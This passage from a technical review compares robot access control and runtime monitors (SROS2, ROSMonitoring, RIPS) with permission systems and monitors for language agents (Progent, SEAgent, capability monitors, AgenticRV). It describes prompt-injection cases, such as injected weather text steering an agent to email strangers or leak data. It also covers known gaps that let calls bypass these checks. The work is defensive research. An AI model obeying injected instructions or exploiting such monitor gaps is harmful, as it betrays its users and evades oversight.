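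Once the robot works, the engineer simplifies the policy. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues group recurring permissions into reusable profiles. They also accept wildcards where names change, such as when robots join and leave a fleet or node names include sequence numbers. A wildcard saves work, but it can cover a channel the owner never considered.

The engineer must also decide how to divide the nodes into enclaves. Navigation2's planning nodes depend heavily on each other and often share processes, so the researchers suggest putting them in one enclave and keeping perception and control in others. They admit that users have little guidance on this decision, and they would like future tools to help. They also list renewing certificates and keys as unfinished work, and SROS2 had no tool for delivering the files securely to a robot.

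The study demonstrates a procedure but does not measure its accuracy. The draft policy records what the robot did, which is not necessarily what it should do. If an unnecessary program publishes on `/cmd_vel` during the snapshot, the draft allows it to keep publishing. Someone who understands the robot still has to read the policy before signing it.

### Access control over Zenoh

A robot that runs ROS 2 over Zenoh does not use the DDS plugins, but its owner can reuse an SROS2 policy. ROS 2's *Setting up security* describes a package, `zenoh_security_tools`, that reads SROS2 policies and keys and writes Zenoh configuration files, which can cover authentication, encryption and access control. In ROS 2's *zenoh security tools*, the developer runs the talker and listener, uses SROS2 to generate a policy from them, and converts it to Zenoh configuration files. If the developer leaves out the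 enclaves, the files contain only access control.

Zenoh's user guide, *Access Control*, describes a configuration that allows or denies messages based on their characteristics and their source or destination. A rule can specify the type of message, its direction and a pattern for the names it covers, and the configuration applies it to particular subjects. In an exercise by ZettaScale Labs, a rule blocks `chatter` messages from leaving through a Wi-Fi interface while other traffic continues. An SROS2 policy cannot express this because it does not refer to network interfaces. Unlike the DDS tutorial, the exercise allows everything by default, so a forgotten rule leaves a channel open instead of breaking the program.

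The two systems also differ in who holds the policy. A DDS participant carries permissions that the owner has signed and other participants can verify. According to *Access Control* in the Zenoh protocol specification, each Zenoh node evaluates its own local configuration, and the protocol defines neither a standard format for rules nor a shared model of identity. The owner therefore has to keep the configurations consistent across the robot, but can change what the listener accepts by editing the listener's configuration, without replacing any file the talker holds. The specification also states that Zenoh adds no encryption of its own, so encryption depends on the underlying connection, such as TLS.

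### Changing and withdrawing permissions

Most ROS 2 graphs change little while the robot runs, as Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues note, so a fixed policy often suffices. But in the multi-robot systems that Deng and colleagues studied, a central planner splits work into subtasks, and a robot needs different permissions for each. For every change, the owner has to sign and deliver a new permissions file, and the participant has to restart because it reads the file only at startup.

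Withdrawing a permission is harder than adding one, because a signature shows that the owner once approved the permission, not that the owner still does. The Cyclone DDS manual that Debian distributes describes the usual remedy, a certificate revocation list, which names the certificates an authority has withdrawn. The list helps only if it reaches every participant that might encounter a revoked certificate. Revoking a certificate also withdraws a whole identity, so an owner who wants to remove access to one topic must issue a replacement identity with fewer permissions. DDS permissions also expire. A short validity period limits how long an outdated permission lasts, but the owner must then renew permissions often, perhaps over an unreliable network.

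Some systems avoid the problem by preparing several fixed sets of permissions. In the fleet software that OSRF documents, people control the robots through a web dashboard, whose server runs a separate secured ROS 2 node for each user role. A signed token determines which node a user reaches, so changing a user's role changes their access with no edits to a DDS permissions file.

### A formal check of SROS2

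Deng and colleagues examined whether SROS2 enforces the permissions that an owner declares. ROS 2 has more than 500,000 lines of code, too many to model directly, so they converted the communication code into a graph of 1,283 elements and removed the error handling, which left 89 functions. They identified 23 of these as critical and used them to work out how nodes communicate.

The model of the system is written in CSP#, a language for modelling concurrent programs that exchange events, and has three kinds of process. An owner declares, for each node and topic, whether the node may publish, subscribe and see the topic's configuration. A node loads its security files and requests permission to publish or subscribe. A participant verifies the files and handles the messages. Separating nodes from participants matters because the owner sets permissions for nodes, while DDS enforces them on participants.

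From the ROS 2 threat model the researchers derived six requirements. One demands that a participant's actual publishing rights always equal those the owner declared. With *declared*(*i*, *j*) for the owner's decision about node *i* and topic *j*, and *actual*(*i*, *j*) for what the node's participant can do, the requirement is

□ [*declared*(*i*, *j*) = *actual*(*i*, *j*)] for every *i* and *j*,

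where □ means "at every moment of every possible run". A matching requirement covers subscriptions. The "always" makes the requirement demanding: a robot that starts with the correct rights violates it if the owner later changes the policy and the participant's rights stay the same.

The Process Analysis Toolkit (PAT), a model checker, searched the model's possible states for violations. When a model checker finds a violation, it returns the sequence of events that led to it. The researchers used the `chatter` sample, which has two nodes and two topics, and argue that a larger system would use the same communication functions in different numbers and orders. The analysis found four weaknesses in SROS2, which arose partly because policy updates did not always take effect. All four were present in each of the three ROS 2 releases examined.

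The small model is enough to establish these failures, which Deng and colleagues also confirmed on simulated and physical robots, but it could not have shown that SROS2 was safe. They wanted the violations their method reports to be real, and they accept that it can miss others, including bugs inside individual functions.

The paper recommends actively revoking outdated certificates and permissions. Its abstract describes this mitigation as implemented in the latest version of SROS2, but according to the body, the developers had only added instructions for manual revocation to Rolling, the development version of ROS 2, and a complete automatic solution did not yet exist. Version 1.2 of DDS Security allows keys to be changed after a revocation, but this helps only if the robot's DDS implementation supports that version.

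Deng and colleagues also wrote a Python library that encrypts each message for a chosen set of recipients. Each recipient checks the sender's key against a list from the owner and discards the message if the key is not listed. This makes enforcement depend less on the sender, but the owner still has to get the updated list to every recipient. When the researchers added the scheme to their model, PAT found no remaining violations. The scheme does not prevent a permitted node from flooding the network.

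### Rules for individual tool calls

In a language agent, the natural place for access control is between the model's output and the tools. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a policy check there. A policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids a tool and can set conditions on its arguments. For the roof-inspection agent, a policy might allow calls to `get_weather` for Leeds and calls to save notes. Progent checks the rules that forbid a call before those that allow it, and it blocks any call that matches no rule. If the forecast contains an instruction to email a stranger and the agent tries to follow it, Progent blocks the call because the policy has no rule for email. By default, the agent then receives an error message and continues with the user's task.

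These rules can be more precise than a DDS permissions file because they cover values as well as names. A payment rule can set a maximum amount, and an email rule can restrict the recipient. Deciding which rules to write is difficult. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a person asks an agent to carry out the instructions in an email from Alice. The agent learns only after reading the email that it has to summarise recent messages and post the summary on Slack, a workplace chat service.

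Progent therefore uses a language model to write the first policy from the user's request and to propose changes as the agent learns more. Ordinary software then decides how to treat each proposal. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ is a narrowing when

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

A solver for logical formulas tests this condition for every tool and every possible argument. Progent automatically applies changes that narrow the policy, such as a rule that limits Slack messages to one recipient. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. An injected instruction may mislead the model that writes the policy, but it can't add a tool unless the approver agrees.

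Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on two collections of simulated attacks. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel, Slack and office work, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and the agents did their ordinary tasks about as well as before. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB involved tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Rules written by hand reduced the figure to zero.

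The main results mostly show that the model wrote sensible policies. They do not measure how much protection approval adds, because the setting approved every expansion automatically. On AgentDojo, the first policy, left unchanged, reduced successful attacks to 2.5%, and human review of the first policy and every expansion reduced them to zero. Only 6% of updates needed approval, which suggests that people could review them without constant interruption.

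*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for covering only tool calls and for relying on policies that are easy to get wrong. It adds that injected text could cause an update to loosen the rules. The solver largely resolves this last problem if the approver is careful, but not if approval is automatic. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that users may approve harmful expansions. They also exclude attacks that affect only the agent's text and attacks that stay within the permissions the task needs. When Progent runs as a separate proxy, it cannot check the agent's built-in tools that bypass the proxy.

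### Labels and paths in SEAgent

A check on a single call can miss how the agent arrived at it. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, address this with SEAgent, a form of mandatory access control, in which a central policy rather than each component determines what is allowed. The developer labels every tool by what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, and how sensitive it is. The developer also labels the tool's output by whether it is trustworthy and whether it is private. Agents and databases have labels too.

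As the agent works on a request, SEAgent builds a graph with an arrow for each tool call, result and message between agents. Before a new call runs, it checks the graph for forbidden paths. One sample policy blocks any path from an external tool with unchecked output to a tool of moderate or high sensitivity that can write or execute. If the weather service has the "unchecked" label and the email tool counts as sensitive, the policy blocks the injected email without the developer having to write a rule that names either tool.

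Paths also help when one agent acts for another. In a case study, an unverified web-browsing agent asked a trusted smart-lock agent to open a door. A check on only the last sender would have allowed the call, because the trusted agent had permission to operate the lock. SEAgent traced the path back to the browsing agent and blocked the call. Operating-system researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with more rights misuses them on behalf of a program with fewer.

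On AgentDojo, 39.14% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent and none against SEAgent. SEAgent also blocked all attacks in an extended version of InjecAgent, another benchmark. Ji and colleagues measured false alarms on 214 ordinary tasks from a third benchmark, API-Bank. They found none in tasks with one or two tools and two in tasks with three or more, a rate of 5.13%. In both cases, the agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment.

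Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted in a real deployment. That would prevent the false alarms, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so it would also let through an instruction planted in an article. Each label applies to a whole tool, though the same tool can return both harmless and harmful text. The labels also stay fixed while the agent runs. Ji and colleagues accept this limitation because it makes decisions predictable and easy to audit.

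SEAgent's effect on ordinary tasks was uneven. It clears the agent's context after each request and uses a separate memory component to retrieve relevant entries. With this component on, average correctness on API-Bank was 68.29%, compared with 72.97% for the unprotected agent. On tasks with two tools, it was 50.00%, compared with 74.39%. SEAgent allows any call that matches no policy, whereas Progent and the SROS2 tutorial deny by default. A missing label or rule in SEAgent is therefore more likely to let a harmful call through than to block a useful one.

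### Withdrawing a tool after an untrusted read

A simpler approach is to take tools away once the agent has read something that a stranger could have written. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, analyses a capability monitor that does this. The monitor keeps a set *C* of the tools the agent may currently use and denies every call to a tool outside it. The set changes as follows:

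- After a trusted input *v*, *C* becomes *C* ∪ *G*(*v*), where *G*(*v*) contains the tools that the input grants.
- After an untrusted read, *C* becomes *C* \ *R*, where *R* contains the tools to withdraw.

For example, an agent that summarises an email may know the user's account number and have a tool for fetching web pages. An instruction in the email could make the agent send the number to an attacker in a web request. If the monitor withdraws the web tool when the agent opens the email, the request fails, but the agent can still write the summary.

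Dongol judges such an agent against a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The agent is secure if an attacker can learn no more about the user's secrets from it than from the reference agent. Dongol's central theorem is that every plan meets this standard if, at the first untrusted read, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call. The theorem assumes that each injection causes a single call, that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. Withdrawing the tools any later leaves a gap in which the agent can still disclose data.

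Dongol's results are proofs rather than measured success rates. The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL checked the theorem and the verdicts on 25 small example agents. Under its assumptions, the theorem covers any behaviour of the model, whereas a benchmark covers only the attacks it contains. Many of the verdicts are narrower, since "secure" applies only to the attack in that example unless Dongol states a wider scope.

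An agent that loses access to a tool cannot complete tasks that need it afterwards. For example, an agent that loses the ability to send once it has read an email cannot answer that email. A monitor that blocked everything would also count as secure under the theorem, so developers have to test usefulness separately. User approval can restore some of the lost ability. Dongol finds that the user should approve the exact call, including its arguments, because an injected call could otherwise use up a general approval to send one email. Even then, an attacker who can observe timing may learn something.

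The theorem also requires a plan that exists before the agent reads any untrusted text. The roof-inspection agent has no such plan because its model picks the next tool at each step. Dongol places such agents outside the analysis. The developer could still install the monitor, but the proof would not apply unless the agent were redesigned.

### How well permissions fit an agent

Tool calls suit this kind of access control in several ways. Like a topic, a tool has a name and a declared type, so software can check each call against a list of permitted calls and refuse any that isn't on it. Permission is easier to withdraw than in DDS because the monitor in front of the tools holds the current list, and a change applies to the next call without a restart or a new signed file. Access control works only if every call passes through the monitor. For an agent with one narrow job, such as reading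 forecasts and saving notes, an owner could write the policy once, much as for the talker and listener.

Permissions are harder to write for general-purpose agents. SROS2 can draft a policy by observing a robot because the robot's graph will probably stay similar from day to day, but an agent's tasks may have little in common. Shi and colleagues point out that sending email is necessary when a user asks the agent to send Alice an update, but dangerous when the user asks for a summary of unread messages. A policy drawn from a week of recorded calls would permit email in both cases. Robot fleets have a milder version of this problem, and the formal analysis found SROS2 weakest where permissions had to change. Progent adapts to each task by letting a language model write the rules, which brings back some of the uncertainty the rules were meant to remove. Its solver can determine that a new policy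 is broader than the old one, but not whether the task justifies the change.

What a permission allows also depends on how much the tool can do. Permission to call `get_weather` is clear because the tool does one thing. Permission to run arbitrary code covers almost anything the machine can do, much as a shared enclave lets a scanner driver control the wheels. Developers can split a broad tool into narrow ones, but each split adds rules and makes the agent more likely to lack something it needs.

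A permitted call can also serve the wrong purpose. In an example from Shi and colleagues, an attacker persuades an agent to prefer the attacker's product among several valid options. Dongol describes a calendar assistant that is allowed to send the user's availability to anyone who requests a meeting. If an injected instruction makes the assistant send that availability in reply to an email that requests no meeting, the disclosure still counts as secure by Dongol's standard, because a genuine request would have revealed the same information. Similarly, a rule that restricts the roof-inspection agent's emails to the homeowner's address prevents it from emailing a stranger, but does not stop an injected sentence from changing the inspection from a dry Thursday to a wet Friday.

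## Monitors placed between robot components

Permissions cannot stop the small robot's planner from sending the wheels a dangerous speed. Since at least 2014, roboticists have published programs that check the contents of a robot's messages, and some can hold back or change a message before it reaches the motors.

### What runtime verification is

Runtime verification checks one run of a system against a property written in a formal language. For the small robot, the property might be that the speed never exceeds half a metre per second. Engineers often write properties in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "within ten seconds" to ordinary logic. A monitor checks the property against a trace, which is a finite sequence of observations from the run, and adding the monitor to the system is called instrumentation (Caldas, Piñera García and colleagues, 2024, *Runtime Verification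 and Field-Based Testing for ROS-Based Robotic Systems*).

In *ROSMonitoring 2.0* (Saadat, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024), a monitor gives one of three verdicts: the property holds, it fails, or the trace so far is inconclusive. For example, if the property is that a robot always obeys a speed limit, a single command above the limit makes it fail. Until then the verdict stays inconclusive, because no finite trace can prove that the robot will always obey the limit.

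Monitoring differs from several related practices. A model checker, such as the one Deng and colleagues used on SROS2, explores every run that a model allows, while a monitor checks only the run that happens, but does so on the real system. In testing, an engineer chooses the situations, even if the test takes place on a working robot in the field. Access control determines who may publish on a topic, regardless of a message's content or the messages before it. Anomaly detection looks for unexpected behaviour, and Martín, Soriano-Salvador and colleagues (2024) distinguish it from rule-based detection in *Towards a Robotic Intrusion Prevention System*. Anomaly detection needs no written property and can catch a fault that nobody foresaw, but it may also raise an alarm over a harmless manoeuvre the robot has never made before.

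A monitor can work offline, on a recording of the run, or online, while the robot moves. Passive observation works either way, but interposition works only online, and it makes the robot wait for each verdict.

### ROSRV and the altered command

In the first generation of ROS, nodes find each other through a central program called the Master. A publisher registers its address there, and the Master passes the address to subscribers. *ROSRV* (Huang, Erdogan and colleagues, 2014) puts another program, RVMaster, in front of the Master. When a motor controller looks up the planner that sends its velocity commands, RVMaster gives it the address of a monitor instead. The monitor receives the planner's commands and passes them on. A firewall hides the real Master so that nodes cannot bypass RVMaster. The nodes' code does not need to change.

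The team tried this on the LandShark, an uncrewed ground vehicle that can tip over if it accelerates too quickly. When the vehicle is moving too fast, a ROSRV monitor can intercept the acceleration command and lower the value before forwarding it, so the vehicle keeps driving but more gently. The program that sent the command is not notified, so it has to infer from the vehicle's movement that the command was not carried out in full.

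Huang and colleagues print one rule in full, which is meant to keep the LandShark from shooting itself with its paintball gun. The rule reads the gun's angle from a topic for joint positions, checks whether it is above −0.45, and drops every message on the trigger topic while the angle is unsafe. It treats the angle as unsafe at the start, so the gun cannot fire until a safe reading arrives. A DDS permissions file could not express this rule, because whether the trigger is allowed depends on a number in a different message.

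Monitoring added a few milliseconds of delay to messages in a system with a little over ten nodes. Huang and colleagues expected trouble with larger robots because all the monitors run in one process. ROSRV also identifies senders by IP address, so it treats a hostile program on a trusted machine as trusted. The design did not last because ROS changed. By 2020, ROSRV still ran only on a ROS release that had lost support in 2014, and ROS 2 has no Master for RVMaster to replace.

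### ROSMonitoring and its separate oracle

Ferrando, Cardoso and colleagues, in *ROSMonitoring* (2020), wanted a tool that would survive new releases of ROS and would not tie engineers to one specification language. They divided the work between a generator, which instruments the robot, a monitor, which handles the messages, and an oracle, a separate program that checks the property. The engineer describes the monitor in a short file. For the small robot, it might begin like this:

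```yaml
monitors:
  - monitor:
      id: speed_monitor
      log: ./speed_log.txt
      oracle:
        url: 127.0.0.1
        port: 8080
      topics:
        - name: cmd_vel
          type: geometry_msgs.msg.Twist
          action: filter
```

If the action is `log`, the monitor records each velocity and lets it through. If it is `filter`, the monitor sends each velocity to the oracle and discards those that break the rule. It can also publish a warning that contains the message, its topic, the time and the broken property.

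Filtering needs a few more lines to name the planner and its launch file. The generator then makes the planner publish on `cmd_vel_mon` instead of `cmd_vel`. The motor controller still listens to `cmd_vel`, so it receives the planner's messages only after the monitor approves them and copies them there. Without those lines, the monitor only observes messages.

This rerouting applies only to the programs the engineer names. Another node can bypass the monitor by publishing directly on `cmd_vel`, unless an access policy reserves that topic for the monitor. The motor controller also now receives the planner's velocity commands from the monitor, so the publisher identifier on those messages no longer identifies the planner, and the monitor's log has to record which commands came from it.

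The oracle receives each message as JSON, a common text format, and returns a verdict. It does not depend on ROS, so an engineer can replace one logic with another without changing the robot. This separation also allows such checkers to be used outside robotics, and *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) connects them to language agents.

Ferrando and colleagues tested a speed rule on a simulation of the Mars rover Curiosity. The rule limited the speed value to 10 in turns and 15 when driving straight. They had found these limits by testing what made the rover roll over. The monitor discarded any command from a person that exceeded them.

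Another experiment measured how much the monitors slowed a system of ten nodes that each published on one topic. At a combined 1,000 messages per second, the monitors had almost no effect. At 5,000, a single monitor made the system take almost four times as long, an overhead of about 270%, while ten monitors with one topic each reduced that to about 9%. At 10,000, even ten monitors could not keep up. The oracle approved every message in constant time, so these figures mostly reflect the work of converting messages and passing them back and forth. The monitor sends messages to the oracle one at a time to preserve their order, so a queue builds up when they arrive too fast. At 5,000 messages per second, delays could reach several seconds, which is far too long for a stop command.

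Dividing the topics among ten monitors can separate two topics that a rule needs to check together. A rule like the one for the LandShark's gun needs a monitor that receives messages from both. The test could not show this drawback.

### Services, message order and long jobs

ROSMonitoring originally handled only topics. Saadat and colleagues added services by having the monitor act as the server to the client and as the client to the server. The monitor checks both the request and the response. If the request breaks the rule, the server never receives it and the client gets an error. A response that breaks the rule is harder to deal with, because the server may already have acted by the time the monitor withholds the response.

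They also dealt with messages that reach the monitor in the wrong order. Messages on one topic normally arrive in the order their publisher sent them, but messages on different topics may not. In their example, a drone's battery reports its charge on one topic, and a supervisor reports "critical" on another when the charge falls below 30%. If the status arrives before the reading that caused it, the monitor reports a violation that never happened.

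ROSMonitoring 2.0 therefore keeps a buffer for each channel and sorts messages by publication time. It releases the earliest message only when every buffer holds at least one, because an empty buffer might mean that an earlier message is still on its way. In the drone tests, the monitor made no mistakes with this ordering but raised frequent false alarms in every run without it.

Ordering messages this way makes a busy channel wait for a quiet one. The supervisor called a service to change the drone's warning lights only when the battery status changed, so after the first call the readings piled up in their buffers until the charge fell to 40%. The monitor can block the system completely if it holds a message that a node needs before sending the one the monitor is waiting for. Saadat and colleagues avoided this by leaving one topic out of the ordering. They built the ordering only for the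 first generation of ROS, and it relies on publication times, which do not by themselves establish causal order across processes.

Support for actions, the ROS 2 pattern for long jobs, came last, in *ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026). ROS 2 builds each action out of three services and two topics, so the monitor uses each goal's identifier to match the messages that belong together, and it tracks which goals are still active.

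The monitor also has to intervene differently at each stage. To block a new goal, it sends the client a rejection, because the client would wait indefinitely for an answer if the goal were silently discarded. Once the server has accepted the goal, the monitor has to request cancellation, because blocking a progress report would only keep the client uninformed while the robot kept driving.

The researchers tried this on a simulated wheeled robot with an arm and a gripper. Its navigation software did not know what the arm was doing, and the arm's software did not know whether the robot was driving. One rule connected the two:

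**G**(*gripper_open_request* ⇒ ¬*navigation_active*),

where **G** means "at every point of the run". The robot picked up a box and set off on a five-metre drive. After two metres, it received a request to open the gripper. Without the monitor it dropped the box. With the monitor it refused the request and kept driving with the box in its grip. Similar rules kept the arm still during a drive and allowed a drive only when the arm was in a compact position. None of this required changes to the navigation or arm software.

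Paltrinieri and Ferrando measured the overhead of monitoring using actions that only computed short number sequences. The median slowdown was 6.52 times, but with one client and one server this added only about 5 to 8 milliseconds per action. That delay would be unnoticeable during a drive across a room, but it would matter for a robot that runs many tiny actions, and the researchers say the current version needs optimisation for such work. They ran one goal at a time, so the figures do not cover several goals competing for the same oracle.

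### Monitors generated from written requirements

An engineer can get a temporal formula wrong, and a faulty monitor may then stop a healthy robot or overlook a real fault. Perez, Mavridou and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring ROS2*, reduce the amount that people have to write by hand. Their example is a passenger-carrying drone that draws too much current in strong wind. The engineer writes the requirement in FRET, a NASA tool that accepts a restricted form of English with fields for the condition, the component, the timing and the response. If *c* is a motor's current, *w* is the wind speed, and *c*₀ and *w*₀ are their thresholds, the requirement is:

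if *c* > *c*₀ and *w* > *w*₀ throughout the last 10 seconds, then *c* ≤ *c*₀ at some moment in the next 10 seconds.

A monitor has no access to future values, so it cannot check this requirement at the moment the condition becomes true. FRET therefore also translates the requirement into a formula about the past, which the monitor can evaluate from values it has already received. A second tool, Ogma, turns the formula into a program in Copilot, a language for monitors. The Copilot compiler produces C code that always finishes in a predictable time. ROSRV's rules could contain arbitrary code, so they had no such guarantee.

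Ogma also generates the ROS 2 node around the monitor. The engineer has to specify in a file, for instance, that the current comes from the topic `motor/current` as a floating-point number. The node then subscribes to the specified topics and publishes a message whenever the drone violates the requirement. In the 2022 version that message is empty, so finding out how high the current rose requires a separate recording. The node only observes, so any reaction has to come from another program that subscribes to its messages.

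The adapter for RTLola, a language that describes properties as calculations on streams of data, also generates its ROS connections automatically. In *A ROS Adapter for RTLola* (2025), Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues used it on a six-rotor aircraft that looked for people near its landing site. A machine-learning detector drew boxes around people in the camera image about three times per second, but it sometimes drew a box where nobody stood. Ordinary image-processing software also looked for round shapes, or blobs, about 20 times per second in depth images from the aircraft's LiDAR, a laser sensor that measures distances.

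The monitor compared the two. Suppose a box has its corner at (*X*, *Y*), width *W* and height *H*. A blob with centre (*x*, *y*) and radius *r* confirmed the box if it lay entirely inside:

*X* < *x* − *r*, *x* + *r* < *X* + *W*, *Y* < *y* − *r*, *y* + *r* < *Y* + *H*.

The monitor stored each blob for 200 milliseconds. The detection software sent every box to the monitor as a service request, and the monitor returned true or false. The ground station showed confirmed boxes in cyan and rejected ones in pink. In flights over mannequins, the monitor confirmed correct detections and rejected a false one.

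Baumeister and colleagues show individual cases but give no overall error rate. They also note that their conversion from LiDAR to camera coordinates works only within a certain altitude range. These limits matter because missing a person at a landing site is worse than raising a false alarm. If the blob detector overlooks someone the camera has found, the monitor rejects a correct warning. The monitor could also accept a box around some other person-sized object, since the rule requires only that something be there. Still, the example shows how a monitor can test a learned model's output against an independent sensor, which is a stronger check than testing whether values fall within a permitted range.

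### RIPS, an intrusion prevention system

Most of these monitors check for faults, but the Robot Intrusion Prevention System (RIPS) also checks for intruders. *Implementing a Robot Intrusion Prevention System (RIPS) for ROS 2* (Soriano-Salvador, Martín-Rico and Guardiola Múzquiz, 2024) describes RIPS as an ordinary ROS 2 node made up of a monitor that collects events and an engine that evaluates rules.

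The engine receives the ROS graph, including which nodes publish and subscribe to each topic, and messages with their topic, type and content. From outside ROS, it can also take alerts from Snort, a conventional network traffic monitor, and emergency signals from an administrator.

A rule has a condition, a question mark and a chain of actions. For the small robot, an owner could write:

```
rules Graph:
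    !topicpublishers("/cmd_vel", "planner") && CurrLevel == __DEFAULT__ ?
        alert("unexpected publisher of velocities"),
        trigger(COMPROMISED);
```

The rule fires unless the planner is the only node that publishes velocities. Rules about messages can search the content for known malicious byte patterns or pass the message to a separate program for analysis. The rule language is strictly typed, so the engine rejects a file that, for example, uses a message condition in a graph rule. Actions can raise an alert, run any program on the computer, change a variable or raise the alert level. By default, only a person can lower the level, but the owner can mark a level as `soft`, which lets RIPS step down from it by one level.

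Soriano-Salvador and colleagues set two conditions for using RIPS. The owner must run SROS2 in strict mode because the rules rely on node identities, though these are less certain when several nodes share a process. The robot's network must also use multicast, which sends each message to all subscribers at once. Otherwise, a hostile publisher could send messages to other subscribers but not to the monitor.

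The researchers tested RIPS on a TIAGo, a wheeled robot with an arm, while it acted as a receptionist at a party, greeting guests, introducing them and offering them a seat. The task used more than 56 nodes and 213 topics. RIPS could not monitor every topic, because subscribing to the depth camera's three-dimensional stream alone slowed the whole robot. The researchers gave RIPS a list of topics to ignore, so an intruder who used only those topics would escape its message rules.

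They ran each test ten times per setting:

| Event | How RIPS noticed it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An unauthorised node subscribed to the front camera | The topic had more than four subscribers | The node received about 0.8 seconds of video when RIPS checked the graph every 0.5 seconds, and about 0.2 seconds when it checked every 0.1 seconds |
| A video recorder tried to send the robot into a restricted zone | The recorder subscribed to the progress reports of the navigation action | RIPS reacted in a median of 0.82 seconds, and the robot did not reach the zone |
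| A node published a message with malicious code | The content matched a known pattern | The median reaction took 0.16 to 0.32 seconds when RIPS watched one topic, and 1.1 to 1.2 seconds when it watched nearly all of them |

A tight SROS2 policy would have refused the camera subscription and the navigation request, so in those tests RIPS is a backup for a policy that is too loose. The rule for the restricted zone also named the recorder in advance, which an owner could do only if they already suspected that node. The malicious message better demonstrates what a monitor adds, although the researchers had given RIPS the exact pattern to find.

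Despite its name, RIPS only observes messages passively, so it can only limit what happens after a harmful message has arrived. At its top speed of 1.5 metres per second, the TIAGo robot travels about 1.25 metres in 0.83 seconds, the average reaction time in the restricted-zone test. The reported worst case in the malicious-message test is under 3 metres. One reported average, 3.8 seconds, would allow 5.7 metres of travel, but the video count from the same runs suggests a delay of only about one second, so that average may be a misprint.

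Much of the delay is avoidable. In a separate benchmark, RIPS spent about 305 milliseconds passing events between its two parts and 16 milliseconds applying the rules, or 8 milliseconds when it compiled them first. The researchers plan to merge the two parts into one program.

### System Modes and the reduced robot

RIPS uses System Modes to change the robot's configuration when it raises the alert level. *System Modes* (Nordmann, Lange and Martín Rico, 2021) describes a framework that groups a robot's components into subsystems and gives each subsystem a set of modes. A mode specifies which components run and with what settings. The planning software can then request one mode instead of adjusting every component, and an inference engine works out from the components which mode the robot is actually in.

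Martín and colleagues defined four modes to match the alert levels of RIPS. Their configuration includes these settings:

| Part of the robot | DEFAULT | ALERT | COMPROMISED | HALT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camera images | on | off | off | off |
| Laser scans | on | on | off | off |
| Velocity commands | on | on | off | off |
| Wheel-based position estimate | on | on | on | off |
| Keep-out zone on the map | off | on | on | off |

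The team tried the modes on a TIAGo robot in a mock industrial space with a high-security area in the middle. The robot started across this area. After 12 seconds the mode changed to ALERT, the camera stopped and the robot planned a new path around the area. From 40 to 47 seconds it was in COMPROMISED mode and could not drive. It then returned to ALERT, continued to its destination and went back to normal at 70 seconds. The team triggered the changes with a hand-built emulation instead of a real detector, so the trial shows only that the robot can change modes safely mid-task. The later RIPS experiments connected the modes to actual detection.

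The modes make a detector more useful because they give it options besides alerting a person, who may take minutes to respond, and shutting everything down. A shutdown stops all the robot's work, even if the alarm is false, and it is dangerous on a flying drone. A robot that loses its camera and avoids one room can still do most of its job, so its owner can use rules that trigger on weaker evidence. However, an intruder who can deliberately set off an alarm can disable some of the robot's functions, which by default stay off until a person restores them.

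### What the monitors assume

All these systems require someone to specify in advance where the relevant messages travel. ROSMonitoring's file lists the topics, Ogma needs a table that links each variable to a topic, and the RTLola adapter stops with an error if it cannot find a topic that the specification uses. RIPS can subscribe to new topics as they appear, but its owner still has to write a rule that applies to them.

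The messages also need declared types with agreed meanings. The rover's limit works because one field holds the direction and another the speed. RIPS can search any content, but only for patterns that someone has already collected.

Rules about the graph depend on it rarely changing. RIPS treated a fifth subscriber to the camera as an intruder because the receptionist program always had four. If the owner adds a legitimate recorder without updating the rule, the robot switches its camera off.

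Finally, the designers assume that the robot is safe after the monitor has acted. This is often true when the monitor blocks a single velocity command, because a wheeled robot can usually stop where it is. Safety is harder to ensure for actions, so Paltrinieri and Ferrando's monitor responds differently before and after a server accepts a goal. It can cancel a drive halfway, but it cannot put the robot back where it started. Similarly, a monitor that stops a language agent after it has sent the first of two emails cannot undo the first.

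## Monitors placed between the components of a language agent

An agent that handles computer failures might collect diagnostics, save a checkpoint, carry out a destructive repair and send a report to an outside party. Its owner may want the repair to wait for a recent approval and checkpoint, and the report to contain no secrets. A monitor for the repair has to remember earlier steps but doesn't need to read the report. Checking the report for secrets requires only its text.

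In *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, Angelo Ferrando presents AgenticRV, a Python package that connects different kinds of monitors to the same agent. He names ROSMonitoring, which he co-wrote, as a direct precedent because it separated collecting messages from checking properties. AgenticRV applies the same separation to MCP, A2A and LangGraph, a framework for building agents as graphs of steps.

### One repair request from start to finish

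Suppose the model asks for the repair before anyone has approved it. The request goes through six stages:

1. Adapter. The developer has wrapped the repair function in AgenticRV's LangGraph adapter, which intercepts the call before the function runs. The adapter creates an event with an identifier, a source, a kind, a time and the data of the call.
2. Projection. AgenticRV selects the parts of the event that a particular monitor may receive. For the repair monitor, the developer listed 17 permitted fields and left out credentials, the report's text and the model's notes.
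3. Abstraction. A short function converts the selected fields into the monitor's input, here a set of true-or-false values in which *remediate* is true.
4. Monitor. Reelay, an existing program for checking temporal formulas, evaluates the rule.
5. Verdict. Reelay returns "violation", and AgenticRV translates this into "reject". The other standard verdicts are "permit", "inconclusive" and "error".
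6. Reaction. A decision manager combines the verdicts of all monitors and picks a reaction that the adapter can carry out. Here it picks a block, so the adapter never calls the repair function. AgenticRV records the block as another event.

The formula that Reelay evaluates at each step is

[*remediate* ⇒ (**O**₆ *approval* ∧ **O**₃ *checkpoint*)] ∧ [*report* ⇒ ¬*secret*],

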